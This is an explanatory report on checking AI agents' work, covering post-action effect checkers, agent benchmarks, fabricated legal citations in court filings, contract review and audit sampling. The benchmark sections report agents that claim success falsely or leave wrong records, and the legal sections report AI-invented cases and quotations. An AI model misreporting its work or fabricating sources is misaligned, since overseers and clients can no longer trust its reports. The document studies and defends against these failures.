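A larger test used 206 public tasks, again with three runs of each version. EffectMatch accepted all 618 fault-free runs and rejected all 492 runs that left wrong records. But the approved outcome for each task was the saved result of an earlier correct run. The test therefore shows only that EffectMatch can detect departures from a known answer, and a company doesn't have a known answer for live invoices.

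The researchers also showed why a check before the action can't replace one afterwards. They made 38 pairs of actions that looked identical beforehand, but one in each pair had a hidden extra effect. Any checker given only the proposed action must treat both actions in a pair alike. GPT-5.6 Sol allowed 8 of the 38 harmless actions, and so also allowed the 8 matching actions with hidden effects. A checker given the results distinguished the two actions in all 38 pairs.

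EffectMatch works only if someone first lists the tables it monitors, the triggers that can change them, and every other route by which the agent's command could have a lasting effect. It does not run a database command if it finds a route that it neither monitors nor blocks. The researchers had set up only three of the 21 database tasks in one public collection. The others needed further work or kinds of support that the prototype lacked.

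A company's main work is likely to be writing the approvals. The researchers chose tasks in which the customer's request and the rules determined the correct answer, but many real requests are less clear. A company can reduce the work by writing one rule for a class of actions, as the controller did for her claims. The check typically added only about a millisecond in tests on simulated business tasks.

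The tests also provide little evidence about the mistakes agents make on their own, because the researchers introduced the faults themselves. When they gave six tasks to three live agent setups, all 108 runs produced the correct changes. These runs showed that EffectMatch could work with those agents, but they contained no natural errors for it to catch.

### Results from ThinkingBox

ThinkingBox, the Microsoft test mentioned earlier, shows how often agents leave the wrong records without deliberate sabotage. Each of its 507 cases starts from a fixed database in a simulated business, such as a hotel group or an insurer. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses the company's tools. Software then compares the final database with the required end state, and the agent fails if a change is wrong, missing or extra. In 30 cases, a language model also checks the agent's final reply.

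Li and colleagues tested 18 models, 20 times on each case. Claude Opus 5 now has the highest average:

| Model | Average success | Cases passed all 20 times | Cases passed sometimes | Cases never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average, but Opus succeeds on every attempt in almost twice as many cases. Its failures are concentrated in fewer cases, so a company that tests each type of task in advance is more likely to find the ones it should leave to staff. With GPT-5.4, a successful trial is weaker evidence that the next attempt will succeed. Some of the variation may come from the simulated customer, another language model that words its replies differently in each run.

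Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models and found that the failures often looked like successes. In 84.9%, the agent ended the conversation normally, with no open question. In 80.9%, it had also called a tool that changes records. In 67.2%, both were true and the last tool response contained no error.

A reviewer who relied on those three signs would therefore accept about two-thirds of the failed runs. The same models succeeded in 41,827 runs. Even if the reviewer accepted every one of those, at least 56% of the accepted runs would be failures:

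53,697 ÷ (53,697 + 41,827) = 56.2%

The share would be lower for today's best models, because the 12 models together failed about two-thirds of their runs.

The databases contained errors that the signs had not revealed. Of the failed runs, 77.6% left a wrong value in a field, 43.3% made an unintended extra change, and 25.4% omitted an expected change. Many had more than one of these faults.

Tool errors during a run can give some warning of failure. Li and colleagues attributed 96.4% of Claude Opus 5's failures to errors or unsuccessful look-ups from which the agent didn't recover. That figure may overstate their importance, because this category took priority when a run had several problems. Stopping every run with a tool error would also be wasteful, since Opus averaged about 1.7 errors per run and agents sometimes recover. In the larger EffectMatch test, the method that discarded runs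 after a tool error lost 21 of the 618 correct results for this reason. A company can instead use tool errors to choose runs for closer inspection.

ThinkingBox probably undercounts false reports. In 477 of the cases, nothing checks the final message, so an agent that makes the right change passes even if it describes the change wrongly. Each case has only one acceptable end state, which excludes work where several outcomes would be reasonable.

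### Before-and-after snapshots in LegacyWorld

Some business software can be operated only through its graphical interface. LegacyWorld tests agents on 28 tasks in such programs and in ordinary Windows software. Domain experts or operational staff confirmed that 18 of the tasks resemble real work.

Each run starts on a fresh virtual computer. Software takes snapshots of the relevant files, database rows and settings before and after the agent works. When the task is to add a patient, the run passes only if the expected row was added and no other monitored data changed. Some tasks also require the agent to return a value, such as a patient's record number, and a wrong value counts as a false success.

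Reintjes and colleagues combine the agent's report with the state of the records. An agent may report success correctly or falsely, and a failed run may leave the records intact or damaged. The counts below are for instructions that experts helped write:

| Agent | Correct success | False success | Failure, records intact | Failure, records damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
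| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 reported success 25 times and was wrong 3 times (12%). Kimi K2.5 reported success 20 times and was wrong 8 times (40%). With instructions that a model had generated from screen recordings, Kimi reported success 16 times and was wrong 9 times (56%).

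GPT-5.4 never damaged the records, but it completed only one task. A company that counted only damage would rank it first, although staff would have to do almost all the work themselves. Still, its failures are easier to deal with than a false success, because someone can repeat a failed task, while a wrong insurance number may stay in a patient's record until a claim goes wrong.

These models are no longer current. Each model attempted every task only once per set of instructions, so the results can't show how consistent the agents were. With 28 tasks, small differences between agents may be due to chance. The snapshots also cover only the records that the researchers chose to monitor.

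### Payments, emails and other outside effects

In both benchmarks, the checker can read every relevant record because the researchers control the whole system. A company can't inspect its bank's internal records or a supplier's inbox, and it can't cancel an email after it arrives.

For services outside the boundary, EffectMatch can restrict the request in advance and read whatever the service makes available afterwards. In 20 runs where the service's response was lost, EffectMatch marked the outcome as uncertain, did not resend the request and stopped the dependent steps. Software that relied only on the response resent the request each time and caused a duplicate.

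Zhang and colleagues also tested changes on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and track problems. EffectMatch reread the record after each change and detected all 40 cases in which the researchers had separately altered a title. It could not show who had altered the title, and it left the change in place.

When reading back isn't possible, the company needs confirmation from whoever received the payment, message or document:

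| Effect | What the company's own system shows | Outside confirmation | What may still be uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | The company sent the instruction. | The bank's statement shows the payment, and the supplier's statement shows its receipt. | Whether the company owed the money |
| Email | The mail server sent the message. | The recipient replies to its contents. | If there is no reply, whether anyone read it |
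| Purchase order | The purchasing system sent the order. | The supplier confirms the quantity, price and delivery date. | Whether the goods will arrive |
| Court filing | The upload finished. | The document appears in the court's own case register. | Whether the court will accept it as valid |

As with suppliers' balance confirmations, the reply should go directly to the checker and not through the agent.

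An action may have gone through even if no confirmation arrived. Suppose a company's $4,200 payment to a packaging supplier times out. The checker should use the original payment reference to ask the bank what happened before anyone sends the money again. If the bank has no record yet, the payment may still be on its way, so the company has to wait to resend it until the bank confirms that it rejected or never received the instruction. If that takes several days, someone should tell the supplier that the payment may be late.

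The workflow should post the ledger entry, check it, and only then release the payment, because the company can correct its own ledger more easily than it can recover money. If a payment goes out wrongly, asking for it back needs its own approval and confirmation. The company should record the error as resolved only after the refund appears on the bank statement.

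## Checking legal citations, quotations and contract terms

In legal work, the records to check against are usually documents, such as a court's opinion (its written decision) or a signed contract. An AI workflow that drafts a brief can't change the opinions it cites, so they are good independent evidence if someone opens them. A lawyer who cites a case makes five claims, and they get harder to check from the top of this table to the bottom:

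| Claim | Evidence | How far software can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists. | The opinion, from the court or an established legal database | Almost completely |
| The quoted words are in it. | The text of that opinion | Software can find the words, but a person has to see whose view they express. |
| It supports the lawyer's point. | The relevant passage, the facts and the result | Software can suggest a passage, and a person has to judge it. |
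| It is still good law. | Later decisions and the current statutes | Software can list later decisions, but the list may have gaps. |
| The brief omits no important contrary decision. | A new search that starts from the legal question | Software can search but can't prove that nothing remains. |

### Does the case exist?

A US citation such as "908 F.3d 49" gives a volume, a series of law reports and a page, so software can look it up in seconds. A careless look-up can still pass an invented case. In August 2025 Steven Feldman, a lawyer in a New York trademark dispute, cited a case called *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC* in a proposed brief. He gave one citation for a 2018 appeal and another for the 2012 decision below it. Neither decision exists, but Judge Katherine Polk Failla, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, described what a reader finds by looking them up:

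| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| 908 F.3d 49 | A page from a criminal appeal, decided in 2018 by a different court |
| 44 F. Supp. 3d 1 | A 2014 decision about pet stores, from the court that Feldman named |
| "himmelstein consumer" on Google Scholar | Three results, including a real *Himmelstein v. Comcast* at another citation, about credit reports |

A program that checks only whether the volume and page exist would pass both citations, and one that searches only for the name might too. The checker therefore has to find a single opinion that matches the name, volume, page, court and year. Publishers abbreviate case names differently, so this rule causes some false alarms, and a person should look at citations that almost match.

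Legal databases can also contain invented cases. In 2023 the judge in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first prominent case about false AI citations, attached a fake opinion to his ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the main US legal databases, at first loaded the fake opinion as ordinary text with working links. They replaced the text with an image within days. Both have also occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same citation.

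A mention in another court's decision doesn't prove that a case exists either. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi judge's order that cited a nonexistent appeal after a law clerk used AI. In October 2026 an appeals court removed the judge from the case. Web searches carry a similar risk because they now return AI-written answers. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a British prosecutor who cited an imaginary case, which the newspaper understood had come from such an answer.

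### Are the quoted words in it?

Software can search an opinion for a quotation after standardizing spaces, line breaks and punctuation. If a lawyer has shortened the quotation, the program can search for each fragment in order.

The program has to search only the cited opinion. In another of his filings, Feldman quoted a sentence that he attributed to *Mata*. Failla could not find it there, but a Google search turned it up in an article about *Mata* on a law firm's website. A program that searched the whole web would have reported an exact match.

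A quotation can also appear in the cited opinion without stating the court's view. Suppose an opinion reads, "The tenant argues that notice by email is enough. We disagree." If a brief quotes the court as holding that "notice by email is enough," a text search will find those words in the opinion and miss the error. A person has to read the surrounding sentences and check that the passage doesn't come from a dissent.

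Revising a brief can undo earlier checks. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

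The clerk had found some errors but might have missed others. The lawyer should have had someone compare every quotation in the revised brief with the court opinions, including quotations that had already passed, because a model asked to fix one sentence may also change the sentences around it.

### Does it support the point?

A real case can have little to do with the sentence that cites it. In a decision published by New York Courts, a party claimed that courts excuse unrepresented people who misunderstand local procedure, and cited a 1986 case in which every party was a company. That case was about whether a court had properly set aside a judgment, so a search tool that compares topics might well have rated it relevant.

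Software can find some of these errors. Law360's *Atty Faces Sanctions Over Fake Quotes In Taco TM Fight* describes a trademark dispute in which a lawyer cited the case *Chambers* for what courts may do under federal evidence rule 201(b). The judge replied that *Chambers* contains nothing about the rule. Searching the opinion for the rule's number would have revealed the same problem. If the search had found the number, the citation could still have been wrong, since a court can mention a rule to say that it doesn't apply.

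A model can reasonably propose the supporting passage, while a program confirms that the passage is in the opinion and a lawyer decides whether it supports the sentence in the brief. The lawyer needs to read enough of the opinion to know what the parties disagreed about and who won. If nobody can find a supporting passage, the citation fails.

The sentence in the brief then needs new support or must be deleted. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, summarises the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in which someone had deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law they were supposed to support. The court did not accept this as a correction and called it a coverup.

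### Is it still good law?

A later court may have reversed or overruled a decision, or a legislature may have changed the statute behind it. Lawyers check for such changes with a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing a case and marks those that treat it unfavourably. Software can run a citator on every case in a brief.

Citators do not all cover the same decisions. In June 2026, Lexis's citator, Shepard's, listed 289 court decisions that cited *Mata*, while Westlaw's KeyCite listed 265, according to UNC Law Library. The difference probably doesn't matter for a case as famous as *Mata*, but a citator could miss the one decision that overruled an obscure case.

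A citator warning also applies to a whole case, while a brief usually relies on one point in it. If a higher court reversed the decision on a different point, the warning is a false alarm. A citator can miss changes to the law made outside the courts. Suppose a 2015 decision holds that a buyer has ten days to dispute an invoice, and the legislature later cuts the period to five. If no court has discussed the decision since, the citator may show no warning, so the checker has to read the current statute as well.

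Courts seldom report reliance on outdated or repealed law in AI-related cases. *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (Blaze News, July 2026) cites a public database of such cases that lists about 1,500 instances of fabricated case law, but only about 30 of outdated advice and 15 of repealed law. The error may be rare, but lawyers also made it long before AI, so a judge who notices it has less reason to suspect that AI caused it.

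### Does the brief leave out a contrary decision?

A brief can omit a contrary decision from the state's highest court even if every case it cites passes the other four checks. Checking the citations can't reveal this omission, just as checking ledger entries can't reveal an invoice that the workflow skipped, so the checker has to start from the legal question.

Absence is harder to check than presence because one page is enough to show that a quotation exists. Showing that no contrary decision exists requires a complete collection of decisions and a search that would have found any relevant one. Let *p* be the chance that an important contrary decision exists, and *r* the chance that a search finds it if it does. If the search finds nothing, the chance that such a decision exists is still:

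*p*(1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − *pr*)

With *p* at 30% and *r* at 70%, that is 0.09 ÷ 0.79, or about 11%. A second, equally good search whose misses are unrelated to those of the first would reduce it to about 4%, while running the same search again would leave it at 11%.

Nobody knows the value of *r* for a real legal question, so these numbers only illustrate the problem. The brief's author and the checker often miss the same decision for the same reason, such as vocabulary. If both search for "waiver" but the court wrote "forfeiture", both may miss the decision. The opponent's brief, a textbook's list of leading cases and the unfavourable decisions in a citator are useful because other people compiled them for other purposes. The checker should record which of these it used, because "no contrary authority found" means little without a description of the search.

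### Flycatcher v. Affable

In his other filings in *Flycatcher*, Feldman skipped even the easiest check. He represented Affable Avenue, one of the companies the toy maker Flycatcher had sued. On June 20, 2025, he asked the court to dismiss the claims against Affable. Two days later Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, emailed him a list of false citations. MacMull counted at least 13 cases that did not exist and eight real ones that lacked the words Feldman had quoted. Feldman did not withdraw the brief, and MacMull told the court about the false citations on June 26.

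At a hearing in August, Feldman said that 14 of 60 cases did not exist. He said he had found cases through Google and then had AI programs review the brief three times. He ran some arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, then used a citation checker called Paxton AI, and finally "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library, but said he didn't have time to go.

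Feldman suggested that the automated checks had introduced errors that he mistook for corrections. Failla found that explanation incoherent and credited only one, that AI had hallucinated the cases. The three rounds of review are therefore Feldman's claim, and the case can't show how well vLex or Paxton AI detects fake citations.

The lawyer's process had no step that could have exposed the citation errors. Further AI reviews may repeat the first one's mistakes, especially if none of them retrieves the opinions. Judge Failla held that even if every word of the lawyer's account were true, he would have broken the federal rule on court filings by submitting cases without reading them. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* quotes a federal appeals court's similar requirement that a lawyer has personally "read and verified" every citation.

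The kind of failure Feldman described could still occur elsewhere, because a program that both checks and rewrites citations can replace a good one with a bad one. A checker that lists problems without changing the text is safer. If a tool does edit the brief, software can compare the versions and show the lawyer every changed citation.

After the first warning, Feldman filed the false *Mata* quotation and then the invented *Himmelstein* appeal. On February 5, 2026, Failla entered a default judgment against Affable, so it lost without a ruling on its arguments. She imposed this severe penalty because Feldman had repeatedly failed to verify his filings and to be candid about them, and she made clear that she did not object to the use of AI itself.

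In October she also ordered Feldman to pay for MacMull's work on the matter. National Law Review (2026) reports an award of $38,877.59, after she cut the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman had limited means. She accepted MacMull's rate of $575 an hour. If looking up a citation takes two minutes, a lawyer charging that rate could have looked up all 60 in two hours for $1,150. Reading each opinion for 20 minutes would have taken 20 hours and cost $11,500.

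### Reviews that never reached the cases

A second lawyer's review can also fail if nobody has assigned that lawyer to read the cited cases, because each lawyer can assume that someone else will do it. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* describes an Illinois case, *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, in which a partner at a firm of about 440 lawyers had used ChatGPT to write part of a brief. She knew that other partners would review it, and they did, but the lead lawyer did not consider reading the cases part of his final review.

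The firm's policy required lawyers who used AI to check its output "meticulously". An earlier version also required approval from the firm's leadership and IT department. Neither requirement produces evidence that anyone opened the cited cases. If a named lawyer recorded each check and the supporting page in a list with one row per citation, the firm could see missing checks before filing.

The lead lawyer argued that only one of the brief's 58 citations was false. The opposing lawyers then identified 14 instances where the cited case did not support the brief's statement, including invented quotations and holdings. They also found AI errors in two earlier filings. Checking only whether the cases existed would have missed most of these problems. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000. It treated the later misstatements about the extent of the errors as more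 serious than the original mistakes.

One false citation is a reason to recheck everything that came from the same process. In *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, a New York appeal, the opening brief cited six nonexistent cases, according to the decision (New York Courts). The total eventually reached 23 fabricated authorities in five filings (Mondaq, 2026).

In *Booker v. U.S. Bank*, a litigant without a lawyer consulted four AI platforms, but his filing still contained four fabricated citations and several false quotations. Mondaq describes this Connecticut case from August 2026 and another in which a lawyer used three AI tools and filed four false quotations and four misrepresented holdings. These cases don't show how often several tools together miss an error, because a court sees only the errors that remain in a filing.

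### The Charlotin database

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, maintains the best-known count of such cases, a public database of court decisions about AI-generated false material. The database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,870 on August 11, 2026. The latest count Vaquill AI gives is 2,184 on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

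These numbers can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have prepared with AI. The October data had 587 US entries involving lawyers. That would be about 0.6% if lawyers had filed 100,000 AI-assisted documents, or about 0.006% if they had filed 10 million.

The count of errors is also incomplete. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on false material, so the count omits fake citations that nobody noticed. In one Kansas case, the court did not determine whether a brief contained fabricated cases, but Charlotin's checking software later identified at least two.

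Some entries record fines and others only warnings, and a filing with one fake case counts the same as a filing with 14. People without lawyers account for 885 of the US entries, so the total is weak evidence about law firms.

A running total can't show whether the problem is getting better. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports research showing that the number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026, although the total kept growing. People may have made fewer errors, or courts may have written about fewer of them.

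The database is more useful for deciding what to check. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. Invented citations made up 53%, misrepresented cases 26% and false quotations 20%. A perfect check on whether cases exist would therefore have missed nearly half of these errors. It would probably miss a larger share of all errors, including those nobody caught, because invented cases are the easiest errors for an opponent to find.

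### How accurate are legal AI tools?

Many legal research tools retrieve documents from a database before they answer, which should make invented cases less likely. *Hallucination Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025), as cited by UNC Law Library, found that leading tools of this kind still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. If errors in different answers were unrelated, the chance that ten answers contained no hallucinations would be about 16% at the lower rate (0.83¹⁰) and about 2% at the higher one (0.67¹⁰).

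These rates can't be applied to today's products, which use newer models. They also describe research answers, and a lawyer who reads the cases will remove some errors before filing.

More recent evidence consists mainly of individual cases. Charlotin's database lists two decisions from April 2026 in which lawyers had used products sold to the profession. One lawyer used CoCounsel and cited one fabricated case and one misrepresented case, and the other used Lexis's Protégé and cited three fabricated cases. Among the 117 US entries that involve lawyers and name a tool, Vaquill AI counted about 57 for ChatGPT or another GPT model and roughly 30 to 40 for legal products. The Straits Times reports that the database suggests specialised tools are more reliable, but the counts alone can't establish that because they don't show how much lawyers use each tool.

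Vendors' descriptions of their products are a poor substitute for tests. Charlotin has tracked vendors' marketing claims about hallucinations and found that most overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly (reported in beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, 2026).

There is even less evidence about citation checkers. No independent test of a commercial citation checker appears to report both its false passes and its false alarms. Charlotin, who is testing his own, says he can't guarantee that it makes no mistakes. A law firm buying a checker should ask for separate results for each kind of citation error. For example, a checker that caught every invented case but no other errors would catch 53% of the LawDistrict errors, and its vendor could truthfully advertise that it catches every invented case.

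### Contract terms

Contract review involves similar claims. The quoted clause must match the signed contract, the reader must apply the contract's definitions and amendments, and the review must not miss a relevant term. Suppose the invented company asks a model what it owes the packaging supplier for the short delivery. The supplier handed 400 cartons to a carrier, and 350 arrived. The contract contains these terms:

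- Clause 6: "The Buyer shall pay for all Delivered Goods at the agreed price."
- Clause 1: "'Delivered Goods' means goods that the Seller has handed to the carrier."
- Amendment 2, signed a year later: "'Delivered Goods' means goods that the Buyer has counted on arrival."

The answer depends on how much of this the model reads:

| Terms the model applies | Amount owed |
|---|---|
| Clause 6 alone, with "delivered" in its ordinary sense | $4,200 (350 × $12) |
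| Clause 6 and the original definition | $4,800 (400 × $12) |
| Clause 6 and the amended definition | $4,200 (350 × $12) |

A model that overlooks the amendment gives the wrong amount but quotes both clauses exactly, so a program that compares quotations with the contract will pass its answer. A model that reads only clause 6 reaches the right amount by luck. A reviewer who checks only the amount would pass that answer, and the model might make the same mistake on a contract where it changes the amount.

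#### Exact quotation

Software can do almost all the work of comparing a quoted clause with the signed file. The main risk is that it uses the wrong file, since a folder may also contain drafts. If the quotation and the checker's copy come from the same draft, they will match even if the parties signed different wording. The company should therefore store signed versions where the workflow can't add or replace files. Scanned contracts need an extra check of numbers and short words, because the software that converts the image to text may drop a word such as "not".

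#### Definitions and amendments

A program can list each capitalised term in a clause, find its definition and follow references such as "subject to clause 9". It can also flag capitalised terms that have no definition in the file, which are often defined in another document. Some contracts define ordinary words without capitalising them, and these are harder to detect. Deciding how an amendment affects the original text can require a lawyer, especially if it changes one clause but not another that depends on it.

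Before checking a contract's terms, the checker needs every amendment. If the file contains Amendments 1 and 3, the numbering shows that Amendment 2 is missing. But if there are two amendments and the file contains only the first, the numbering shows no gap. To catch this, someone can compare the file with the company's register of signed contracts, or ask the supplier to send its list of amendments directly to the checker.

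#### Missing terms

A review can miss a contract term. Suppose the company asks whether there is a deadline for reporting a short delivery. The model searches for "short delivery", finds nothing and answers that there is no deadline. But the contract incorporates the supplier's standard terms, which require the buyer to report "any discrepancy" within five working days. If the company relies on the answer and waits, it may lose the right to dispute the $600.

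A better method is to list all the documents that make up the contract and have the model answer the question separately for every clause. If there are 84 clauses, a program can confirm that there are 84 answers. The model may still misread the clause about discrepancies, but a reviewer can see the "no" next to that clause and check it. If the model only states that the contract has no deadline, the reviewer can't tell which clause it misread.

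A contract can also lack a term that the company needs, such as a limit on its liability. Reading the clauses won't reveal this unless the reader knows what to expect, so the check has to start from the company's list of required terms. For each term, the model should either quote the clause that meets the requirement or report that it found none. A lawyer then has to read the quoted clauses, because a clause headed "Limitation of liability" may limit only the supplier's liability.

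## Testing compliance over a period by samples and planted errors

To learn whether a control (a check the company relies on) worked all quarter, someone has to test it across the quarter, usually on a sample. A lawyer who reads every case cited in one brief learns whether that brief is sound, but not whether the firm checked the other briefs it filed that quarter. Likewise, checking one invoice doesn't show whether the company checked the others.

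### One payment and a whole quarter

Suppose the invented company makes 30,000 supplier payments a quarter, one for each invoice. As a control against short deliveries, a program compares each invoice with the warehouse's count and holds the payment if the supplier has billed for more than arrived. In August the warehouse's file fails to load for four days, and 1,500 payments go out without a comparison. The workflow gets 4% of invoices wrong, so about 1,440 of those payments are correct anyway. Someone who checks one of the 1,500 payments will probably find nothing wrong, although the control failed for all of them.

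The PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, also distinguishes control failures from errors in the accounts. A payment without evidence of the required approval is a control failure but may still be proper, so auditors expect errors to be less frequent than control failures. The company can measure both rates on one sample if it counts the two separately.

According to the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which covers audits of internal control, testing over a longer period provides more evidence than testing over a shorter one. Tests close to the date of management's assessment also provide more evidence than earlier ones.

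### The procedure

The controller starts by writing down what counts as a failure. A payment fails if it went out without a comparison, if the program made the comparison but released a payment it should have held, or if the evidence is missing. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors ordinarily treat an item they can't test as a failure too. If the controller skipped payments with missing evidence, the result would leave out the August payments, because the program kept no record of comparisons it never made.

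Next, she fixes the population. She takes the list of payments from the bank's statements because the program's log lacks the 1,500 payments that matter most. A list of the payments the program held would also be unsuitable, since it can reveal false alarms but not false passes. She saves her list and its total so that nobody can add or remove items later.

She then draws the sample at random from the whole quarter, with every payment equally likely to be chosen. A sample of only last week's payments would leave out August, though it would be easier to collect. She should draw the sample after the quarter ends, so that nobody can take special care over the chosen payments.

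For each payment in the sample, a checker redoes the work from source records. The PCAOB ranks redoing a control as the test that ordinarily produces the most evidence, followed by inspecting documents, watching people work and asking them. The checker should work out the correct payment from the order and the warehouse's count before seeing what the workflow paid, because people easily accept a plausible figure already on the screen.

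Redoing the AI's work can also reduce how much a company needs to document about it. COSO is a private body whose internal control framework is widely used in the United States. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) treats a manager who approves a model's matches after seeing only its output as relying on the AI. The company should then keep the prompt, configuration and model version, the reasons for its sampling, and a record of how it resolved exceptions. If someone redoes the matching on all items or a sample, the company may need proportionately less evidence. This is lenient when the sample is small, because nobody has redone the rest.

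Finally, the controller finds the cause of each failure. If a failed payment in the sample dates from the August outage, she should look up every payment from those four days, not just correct that one. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports similar advice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. After an AI error affects customers, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each and independently verify that it has completed the remedy. A corrected payment still counts as a failure in the sample result, and the controller can't replace it with another payment.

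### How many items to test

The August outage affected 5% of the quarter's payments, so a randomly chosen payment has a 95% chance of missing it. The chance that *n* payments all miss it is 0.95ⁿ. If the controller wants that chance to be at most 5%, she needs:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4

She therefore needs 59 payments. For any failure rate *p*, the sample size *n* must satisfy (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. When *p* is small, the minimum *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*.

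This calculation assumes that the checker recognises every failure in the sample. If the checker misses 40% of them, a 5% failure rate looks like a 3% rate, and the sample has to grow to 99:

(1 − 0.6 × 0.05)ⁿ = 0.97ⁿ ≤ 0.05

| Failure rate to detect | Sample if the checker finds every failure | Sample if the checker misses 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

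With only 59 payments and a checker who misses 40% of failures, a control that fails 5% of the time has a 17% chance of showing no failures. A larger sample reduces that chance, but if the checker always misses one kind of failure, even examining all 30,000 payments won't reveal it. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk and notes in its standard that an auditor may overlook errors in the documents he examines.

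The size of the population hardly matters unless the population is very small. A sample of 59 works about as well for 30,000 payments as for 10,000, because the chance of missing a failure on each draw depends on the failure rate. If the company had only 80 payments to test, four of them failures, a sample of 42 would be enough, because each draw would remove a noticeable share of the payments.

#### Choosing the limit

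In a PCAOB example close to the first row of the table, an auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate and finds no failures in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low. A control that fails at least 5% of the time would produce a sample with no failures less than one time in twenty. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 5%.

A 5% limit on the share of wrong invoices would be too loose to show that the checks had achieved anything, because the workflow gets 4% wrong before any check. To test for a rate of 1%, or 100 wrong invoices a month, the company needs to sample 299 invoices. If each takes ten minutes to redo, that is about 50 hours of work, while testing for 0.1% would take about 500. Where software can compare the records, it makes more sense to have it compare all of them and keep people for the questions that need judgment.

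#### When the sample contains a failure

A test that allows no failures often rejects a good control. If only 1% of payments fail, a sample of 59 has a 45% chance of containing at least one failure. The controller can instead plan to accept one failure in a sample of 93, which gives the same protection against a 5% failure rate. The control with a 1% failure rate would then pass about 76% of the time instead of 55%.

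She has to choose between these plans before she sees any results. Suppose she tests 59 payments, finds one failure, and only then extends the sample to 93. A control that fails 5% of the time now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from about 5% to 7.5%.

A sample can also fail the test when its failure rate is below the limit. The PCAOB says that an auditor who finds two failures in 60 items, a rate of 3.3%, may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding a 5% limit is too high. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain two failures or fewer about 42% of the time.

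### Sampling by money value

A random sample of invoices gives a $50,000 invoice the same chance of selection as a $1,000 one. A company that mainly wants to know how much money it has overpaid can weight the sample by value. The controller numbers every dollar in the population, draws dollars at random, and checks the invoice each dollar belongs to. A $50,000 invoice is then 50 times as likely to come up on each draw as a $1,000 invoice.

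Suppose that in one month the company receives 9,900 invoices for $1,000 and 100 for $50,000, and that 20 of the large ones are wrong. They make up 0.2% of the invoices but 6.7% of the money:

| Method | Chance that 59 draws include a wrong invoice |
|---|---|
| Every invoice equally likely | 1 − 0.998⁵⁹ ≈ 11% |
| Every dollar equally likely | 1 − 0.933⁵⁹ ≈ 98% |

The company could also check all 100 large invoices and sample the rest. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine an item individually when they can't justify accepting any sampling risk for it, for example because an error in that item alone could exceed the amount they can tolerate.

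Weighting by recorded value works badly for understated amounts. If the model enters a $14,000 invoice as $1,400, that entry has a tenth of the chance of selection it should have, and an invoice missing from the ledger has none. Using the amounts in the suppliers' own files avoids both problems, provided the company has all the files. Weighting by value is also unsuitable when harm doesn't depend on money. A missed court deadline can be as serious in a small case as in a large one, and a test of whether managers approved payments should not ignore small payments that someone made by splitting a large one to avoid the approval limit.

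### Planting errors to test the checker

The calculation for the less reliable checker assumed a miss rate of 40%. The company can measure the actual rate by planting known errors in the work and counting how many the checker misses. The test also needs work known to be correct, because a checker that flags everything would find every planted error.

The controller might begin with 700 past invoices that two people have independently verified against source records. She leaves 500 unchanged and plants an error in each of the other 200, for example by raising the billed quantity above the quantity received. She then mixes the invoices, hides the list of errors from the checker, and runs the test in a copy of the system so that no planted error leads to a payment.

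Suppose the checker flags 140 of the 200 planted errors and 10 of the 500 correct invoices. It catches 70% of the planted errors, so its false-pass rate is 30%. Its false-alarm rate is 2%.

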